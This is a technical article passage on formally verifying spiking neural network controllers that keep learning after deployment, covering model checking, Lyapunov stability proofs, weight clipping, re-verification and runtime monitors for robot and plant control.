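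A neuron with leak factor 0.5, threshold 1 and one input synapse of weight 0.49 never fires under constant input, because by the never-fires bound its potential stays below 0.49/0.5 = 0.98.

Suppose the neuron also has a second synapse, with a fixed weight of 1, which can make it fire without input from the first. The first synapse follows STDP, with A₊ = 0.02 and an effect that halves with each step of delay. If a spike on the first synapse comes one step before a spike on the second, the neuron fires and the first weight rises by 0.01. After two such pairings, the first weight is 0.51. If only the first synapse then receives a spike at every step, the potential rises from 0.51 to 0.765, 0.893, 0.956, 0.988 and 1.004, and the neuron fires at the sixth step.

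Without the second synapse, the original proof would have remained valid, because STDP strengthens a synapse only when the receiving neuron fires, and this neuron would never have fired. An error-driven rule could raise the weight even without a spike from that neuron. Whether a proof remains valid after learning therefore depends on the learning rule and the inputs, and the never-fires bound includes neither.

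### What each method has to add

In an automaton, every plastic weight becomes a variable that the model checker must track, along with the traces. Four neurons that all inhibit one another and each receive one input have 16 synapses. With 101 possible values per weight, the weights alone have about 10³² combinations. The theorem that a neuron retains nothing from before its last spike also fails, because changes to the weights persist after a spike.

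An SMT or MILP solver can handle some forms of plasticity with linear constraints. A changing weight times an all-or-nothing spike is either the weight or zero, so the solver can treat it as two linear cases. The STDP rule above, applied through traces, also stays linear because it adds a trace to the weight only when a spike occurs. The constraints become nonlinear when the model multiplies two continuous variables, such as activity and error, reward and eligibility trace, or a changing weight and a filtered spike train. MILP cannot represent these products exactly, and solvers for nonlinear arithmetic are usually much slower.

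Some hand proofs still apply unchanged when synaptic weights vary. The delayer described earlier repeats its input because each incoming weight is at least the threshold. This proof depends only on the weight at the current step, so the weight can change as long as it never drops below the threshold.

The proof must also cover a longer period. A controller that resets its potentials between decisions does not reset its weights, so a proof about one decision no longer covers the next. At 100 decisions a second, an average rise of one millionth per decision takes the weight from 0.49 to 0.50 in 100 seconds. A slower drift might take months, so the proof would have to cover the device's whole working life.

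The specification must also describe the inputs that drive the learning. In the example, reversing the order of the two input spikes would weaken the first synapse instead of strengthening it, so two identical controllers can end up with different weights after receiving the same number of spikes. The engineer has to limit the possible input histories or prove the property for every set of weights that those histories could produce.

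### Learning before deployment

These difficulties mostly disappear if learning stops before the controller goes into service, because the engineer can then check the final weights. De Maria and colleagues go further and use the model checker itself to find the weights, with an algorithm called Advice Back-Propagation.

1. The engineer writes the desired output as a temporal-logic formula. For example, AF(g = t ∧ spike) requires an output neuron to fire at time t, where g is a clock that never resets.
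2. The model checker tests the network. If the formula holds, the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, the failure indicates either that the output neuron should have fired or that it should not have fired.
4. The algorithm changes the neuron's incoming weights and passes advice back to the neurons that feed it, following the table below. It visits each neuron once, so loops in the network cause no endless recursion.
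5. The model checker tests the new weights.

| Advice to a neuron | Its incoming weights | Excitatory senders | Inhibitory senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| should have fired | rise | those that were silent should have fired | those that fired should not have |
| should not have fired | fall | those that fired should not have | those that were silent should have fired |

The printed pseudocode would never change a weight, because its correction procedure stops immediately at an output neuron and every correction starts at an output neuron. Anyone reimplementing the algorithm has to skip the output-neuron check on the first call.

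The main case study is the mutual-inhibition network described earlier, in which the first of four neurons should win. The input weights start at 1 and the inhibitory weights at −1. The algorithm ends with input weights of 0.041, and with inhibitory weights of −0.719 onto the first neuron and −0.817 onto the other three. All four neurons receive the same input, so the first wins because it is inhibited less.

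A second version of the algorithm corrects the weights during simulation, so it checks only the runs it simulates. For a three-neuron network, the algorithm needed five rounds of corrections to silence the two losing neurons. But their final excitatory weights are so low that their potentials could never exceed 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.75. They would stay silent even without inhibition, so the network meets its specification without competition.

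The two versions also produced different weights for the diamond network. The first neuron's input weight is 0.3 after model checking and 0.2 after simulation. If that neuron receives one spike per accumulation period, it fires in the second period with either weight. Its potential exceeds the threshold of 0.35 by 0.183 with the larger weight, but by only 0.006 with the smaller one. If further learning lowered the smaller weight by 0.01, the potential would not reach the threshold in the second period, and every spike would come a period later.

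Advice Back-Propagation is not a model of STDP. As De Maria and Di Giusto point out in *Parameter Learning for Spiking Neural Networks Modelled as Timed Automata*, it relies on external feedback and lets an excitatory synapse become inhibitory, which STDP implementations usually forbid. The algorithm can also run forever if no weights satisfy the formula, for example when the formula requires spikes closer together than the refractory period allows.

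Another approach is to include the learning algorithm in the model and check whether it succeeds. *Analysing neurobiological models using communicating automata* (Su, Gomez and Bowman, 2014) used the model checker SPIN and found that GeneRec, a biologically plausible learning rule, was less stable than backpropagation, the standard training method for conventional networks. Earlier work from the same group used Uppaal to check that a conventional network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output learns XOR (true when exactly one input is true) within 5,000 time units and still answers correctly during further training.

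That last property resembles what a controller needs, because learning never stops in the model. But the network receives only the four XOR inputs, whereas an engineer can't list all of a robot's future measurements in advance. No model checking of STDP in a working controller seems to have appeared by October 2026, though some work may describe the problem in other terms.

### Stability proofs that include learning

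Control theory can prove properties of a controller that never stops learning. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which measures as a single number how far the whole system, including the weights, is from its ideal state. If that number can never increase, the plant's state and the weights both stay bounded.

Suppose x is a plant's distance from its target, a fixed controller contributes −kx, and one neuron with activity y helps to cancel an unknown load. Its output weight d is adjustable, and d* is the unknown value that would cancel the load exactly. The plant and an error-driven learning rule are

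x′ = −kx + y(d − d*) and d′ = −αyx

Take V = x²/2 + (d − d*)²/(2α). Its rate of change is

V′ = −kx² + xy(d − d*) − (d − d*)yx = −kx²

The two terms containing the unknown d* cancel, so V never increases, regardless of the load or how the neuron's activity varies. If the activity stays bounded, x also tends to zero, even if the weight never reaches d*.

The same calculation limits the error during learning:

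|x(t)| ≤ √(x(0)² + (d(0) − d*)²/α)

If the plant starts at its target with the weight wrong by 1, and α is 0.25, this bound is 2. If the plant becomes unsafe at a distance of 1, the bound is too large to prove it safe, even though the stability proof is correct.

*Closed-Loop Neuromorphic Benchmarks* (Stewart, DeWolf and colleagues, 2015) explains how this theory leads to spiking controllers. Slotine and Li's original result assumes that a weighted sum of known functions describes the load exactly. A spiking network replaces those functions with the activity of many different neurons. This rule consistently improved control in randomly generated simulations with up to 15 joints, but the neurons only approximate the load. With an approximation error ε, the calculation becomes V′ = −kx² + xε. V can rise whenever |x| is below |ε|/k, and the weights can drift.

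*A spiking neural model of adaptive arm control* (DeWolf, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) simulates a three-link arm that adapts to unknown changes in its dynamics and geometry. The abstract claims that both kinds of adaptation are mathematically stable. Later hardware work builds on this theory. In *Nengo and Low-Power AI Hardware for Robust, Embedded Neurorobotics*, a Loihi chip updates the weights while a physical arm carrying an unexpected load reaches for targets, and the paper cites the earlier work for the proof. *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2020) likewise cites earlier work for stability. Before relying on such a proof for a particular chip, an engineer should check that it allows for rounded weights, spiking noise and delayed updates.

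Gilra and Gerstner (2017), in *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning*, give a detailed proof for much larger networks, with 2,000 to 5,000 neurons per layer. The network learns a forward model, which predicts how an arm will respond to a command but does not control it. During learning, the prediction error feeds back into the network with a large gain and also drives the weight changes. Their Lyapunov function adds up the squared errors and the squared distances of all weights from their ideal values, much as V does above. It shows that the prediction error tends to zero under six assumptions:

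- The fixed feedback and readout weights match each other.
- Some set of weights reproduces the arm's dynamics perfectly.
- The network can observe the arm's state.
- The arm moves slowly compared with the synapses, the feedback and the time scale of learning.
- The plastic weights stay bounded.
- The commands and the arm's state stay bounded.

Gilra and Gerstner name the second and fifth assumptions as caveats. A finite network is unlikely to match a real arm perfectly, and the mismatch can make weights drift without limit, so something else has to keep them bounded. The proof also replaces spike trains with smooth averages at several points. The rule it derives smooths the error over 20 milliseconds, while the simulations smooth it over 200. The proof is good evidence that the design is sensible, but it is not a guarantee for the simulated spiking network.

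*Non-linear motor control by local learning in spiking neural networks* (2017) extends the method to motor control. *Learning arbitrary dynamics in efficient, balanced spiking networks using local plasticity rules* (2017) derives another local rule from a Lyapunov function, again for a network that learns to reproduce given dynamics.

Other results cover only part of the problem. Kang and Banerjee (2017), in *Learning Feedforward and Recurrent Deterministic Spiking Neuron Network Feedback Controllers*, model a learning spiking controller and its plant as one hybrid system, but they determine its stability region by experiment. Xu and colleagues' disturbance observer, described earlier, adapts thresholds, not weights. *Unsupervised Learning of a Hierarchical Spiking Neural Network for Optical Flow Estimation* (2018) proves that weights settle under one STDP rule, assuming a single synapse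 per connection and no delay, but the proof does not include a plant.

### Freezing or clipping the weights

If the engineer freezes the weights, the earlier methods apply in full again, provided the engineer also freezes any adaptive thresholds and verifies the values stored on the device. However, the controller can then no longer adapt. An arm that had learned to carry an unexpected load, for example, would sag again under the next one.

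Clipping allows some learning by keeping each weight between a lower and an upper limit. These limits form a box, and the engineer proves the property for every point in it. In the example, the never-fires bound holds for any weight up to 0.5, so the device can clip the weight at 0.499 to leave room for rounding. If the potential is below 1 at one step, it is at most 0.499 + 0.5 = 0.999 at the next, even if the weight has changed in between. The weight can therefore vary between 0 and 0.499 for the device's whole life without making the neuron fire under input from that synapse alone.

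The weights of ten plastic synapses must sum to less than 0.5, so equal limits would be 0.0499 each. Clipping the sum instead would let one synapse grow while the others shrink. In a larger network, the solver has to treat every weight as a variable, with a new value at each step where learning can occur. Checking only the largest weights is not enough, because a stronger synapse can activate an inhibitory neuron and silence its neighbours.

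Many learning rules already clip their weights, but often to ranges too wide for a proof. *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* keeps excitatory weights between 0 and 80 and inhibitory weights between −80 and 0. A property that holds for all weights in these ranges would have to hold even when every weight is zero and the synapses have no effect.

Some rules produce a box of their own. In the optical-flow network, the update for a weight W that starts at w₀ is

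ΔW = η(e^(−(W − w₀))(e^X − a) − e^(W − w₀)(e^(1−X) − a))

where X is the normalized trace of the sending neuron and a is a constant below 1. Setting ΔW to zero shows that, for X between 0 and 1, the resting weight is within ½ln((e − a)/(1 − a)) of w₀. For a = 0 this is 0.5. Each update moves the weight towards its current resting value, so with a small enough learning rate the weight never leaves that interval.

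A closed loop can become unstable as its weights change, even if the plant has been shown to be stable for each fixed weight in the box. Suppose a mass on a spring follows q″ = −cq, apart from light damping, and the controller sets the stiffness c to 1 or 4. The mass is stable if c stays at either value. But if c is 4 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and 1 whenever it moves away, the swing nearly doubles each time the mass crosses the centre. A learning rule that responds to the mass's motion could produce this pattern.

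The inverted pendulum from the section on stability guarantees does not have this problem. Its sensor reports y = q + q′ and its command is −ky, so

y′ = q′ + q″ = q′ + q − ky = (1 − k)y

In the conventional loop, if the gain k always stays above some value greater than 1, y shrinks to zero however k changes, and so does the angle. Petri and colleagues' emulation guarantees for the spiking version, including the tolerance for small parameter errors described earlier, apply to a constant gain. If the gain changes during operation, the engineer also needs to bound the error that each change adds.

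### Verifying again after each update

Another option is to let a copy of the network learn while the controller runs on its last verified weights. When the copy passes the check, its weights replace the old ones. Every command then comes from a verified network, but the error that drives learning reflects the old weights.

How well this works depends on the solver's speed. The output-range checks described earlier took from a fraction of a second to nearly three hours. To save time, each check can prove the property for all weights in a small box around the new ones, so the next check is needed only when a weight is about to leave the box.

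Checking the controller after every update works best when the learning rule makes a few large updates. *Learning-to-learn enables rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing* (2024) trains a network so that a single weight update teaches it to move a robot arm along a new path, so one check per path might be practical. In *FireFly-P* (2026), a reconfigurable chip adjusts the weights of a robot controller continuously, which makes checking every update unrealistic.

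The engineer also needs to know which weights the chip will use. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) uses a simulator that reproduces Loihi's digital hardware cycle by cycle to prepare a network for learning on the chip. The same simulator could serve as the model for verification. Analog circuits are harder to reproduce. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tests an online learning rule on a partly analog chip and leaves building the rule into the chip to future systems. As long as the updates come from outside the chip, an ordinary computer could check or clip them before they are applied.

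Switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe, as the spring example suggests. Before each replacement, the engineer must confirm that the new controller is proven safe from the plant's current state. An output-range proof doesn't need this check if the potentials restart at zero for every decision.

### Overriding unsafe commands

A runtime monitor checks each command before it reaches the motor. If the required property is an output range, the monitor only has to replace any command outside the range with the nearest limit. The property then holds whatever the network learns. But commands within the range can still make a pendulum fall, so protecting the plant requires a monitor that also reads its state and can switch to a fallback controller.

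Suppose x′ = x + u, the motor limits u to between −1 and 1, and the plant must never reach |x| = 1, because no permitted command can bring it back from beyond that point. The monitor reads x every 0.1 units of time. In the worst case, the network pushes outwards at full strength until the next reading, which takes x to

1.105(x + 1) − 1

From 0.8 this gives 0.99, which is still safe. The monitor therefore lets the network act if |x| is at most 0.8, and otherwise applies full force towards zero until the next reading. When |x| is between 0.8 and 1, that force always moves the plant towards zero, so |x| never reaches 1. This proof has no time limit and holds for any network and learning rule. It assumes that the plant's equation is right and that the monitor and motor respond immediately. If the measurement can be wrong by 0.05, the monitor has to take over at 0.75 instead.

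Overrides can also distort learning. The SpiNNaker 2 paper explains that an error-driven network acts somewhat like the part of a PID controller that accumulates past error. If the monitor blocks the network's commands while the error persists, the weights may keep growing without any effect on the plant. When the network regains control, its commands may be much too strong and trigger another override. Pausing the weight updates during an override avoids this build-up, and the safety proof still holds because it does not depend on the weights.
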